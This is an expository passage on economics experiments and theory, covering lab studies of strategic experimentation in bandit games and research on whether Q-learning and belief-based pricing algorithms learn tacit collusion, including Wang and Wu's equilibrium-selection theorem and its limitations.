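Players switch frequently when they take turns experimenting in a Markov perfect equilibrium, whereas in the best equilibrium that uses history, everyone experiments until a common cutoff. The working paper presents the frequent switching as strong evidence for Markov play. The published version, *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), reports only that subjects behaved in more complex ways than the welfare-optimal equilibrium predicts. Subjects could also have switched often for other reasons, such as confusion or a wish to share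 the cost fairly.

Subjects played six games, each with random outcomes drawn in advance. Because an early success affects the rest of the game, the *Supplement to “Bandits in the lab”* (2021) analyses each game separately to check that the findings do not depend on a few lucky draws.

*Be My Guinea Pig* reports similar results from a simpler experiment. It concludes that players undervalue information but still act strategically on the value they see in it. In at least 96 percent of the cases where only one player tried the risky option in the first period, it was the player predicted to do so.

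### Algorithms that learn to collude

Firms increasingly let software set their prices, and such software might learn to collude without being told to. In 2021, Emilio Calvano and co-authors tested this possibility by simulating a market adapted from Green and Porter's model. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The programs did not communicate, but with enough time to learn, they came to restrict competition and to respond to low prices with price wars. These wars were harsh at first and then faded, and either cheating or weak demand could trigger them, as in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

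Simulations of this kind show that particular programs can collude in a particular market. They do not explain why the programs end up there and not in a competitive equilibrium, which also exists. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove such a result for a different kind of learning:

1. Each firm has a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays almost a best reply to it for a long stretch of periods.
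2. At the end of the stretch, firms may run a statistical test of whether the signals they saw fit their beliefs.
3. If the test rejects a firm's belief, the firm draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it, but sometimes tries a new one anyway. The more profit it expects, the less often it does this.

In the last step, the firm tries a new belief with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the firm's expected discounted profit and f is a positive, increasing function. If ξ is 0.01, a firm with f(V) = 1 tries a new belief after 1 percent of the tests it passes, and a firm with f(V) = 2 does so after 0.01 percent.

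The least satisfied firm is therefore the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. As ξ approaches 0, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where f(V) for the least satisfied firm is as high as possible. If all firms use the same f, these equilibria maximize the lowest profit.

To apply this result to repeated games, Wang and Wu let strategies depend only on the last L public signals. These signals are then the state of a stochastic game with finitely many states, and a Markov equilibrium of that game is a PPE of the repeated game. Because the firms learn only approximately correct beliefs and best replies, they reach an approximate PPE, in which no firm can gain more than a small amount by deviating after any public history.

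Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum of f(V). A firm that remembers L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one, so every equilibrium that learning could select with the shorter memory is still available. But the number of states grows quickly with memory length. With two possible signals there are 1,024 histories of length ten, and with 100 possible signals there are 10 billion of length five.

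Wang and Wu then consider firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, have long enough memories and monitor one another accurately enough, the learning rule can be set so that every firm earns more in the long run than the least profitable firm does under Cournot competition. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same amount. Permanent Cournot competition is still an equilibrium, but learning does not select it.

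The proof uses a cartel whose firms produce less than their Cournot outputs. After a suspicious signal, they return to Cournot competition for a fixed number of periods, long enough for the lost profits to exceed the gain from cheating. The signal reports each firm's output separately, with errors that are rarely large enough to look like cheating, so the result largely avoids the problem of false alarms that Green and Porter's firms face. It does not show that learning produces near-monopoly profits when false alarms are common.

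The learning process also requires a lot of coordination. Firms must know the payoffs and how signals depend on actions, change their strategies at the same times, and repeatedly restart the game with empty memories to collect data. A small ξ makes the selection sharper but slower. A firm that explores after 0.01 percent of its tests needs 10,000 tests on average to leave a poor equilibrium, and each test uses data from many periods. Demand, costs and competitors in a real market could change long before then.

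The theorem also takes the exploration rule as given. A firm whose rule makes it explore more at the same profit can steer the outcome in its own favour, so firms may want to choose different rules. The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" include learning rules that someone has to choose.

Neither simulations nor experiments can measure how common collusion is in real markets, because the researcher chooses the payoffs, the signals and the opponents. Aoyagi and Fréchette warn that their subjects had only two actions and one signal. Real firms may face new competitors, rivals that use different software, and fines if the authorities detect collusion. To judge whether particular pricing programs are colluding, an investigator would need to know what data each program receives, how much past data it uses and how it responds to a rival's price cut.
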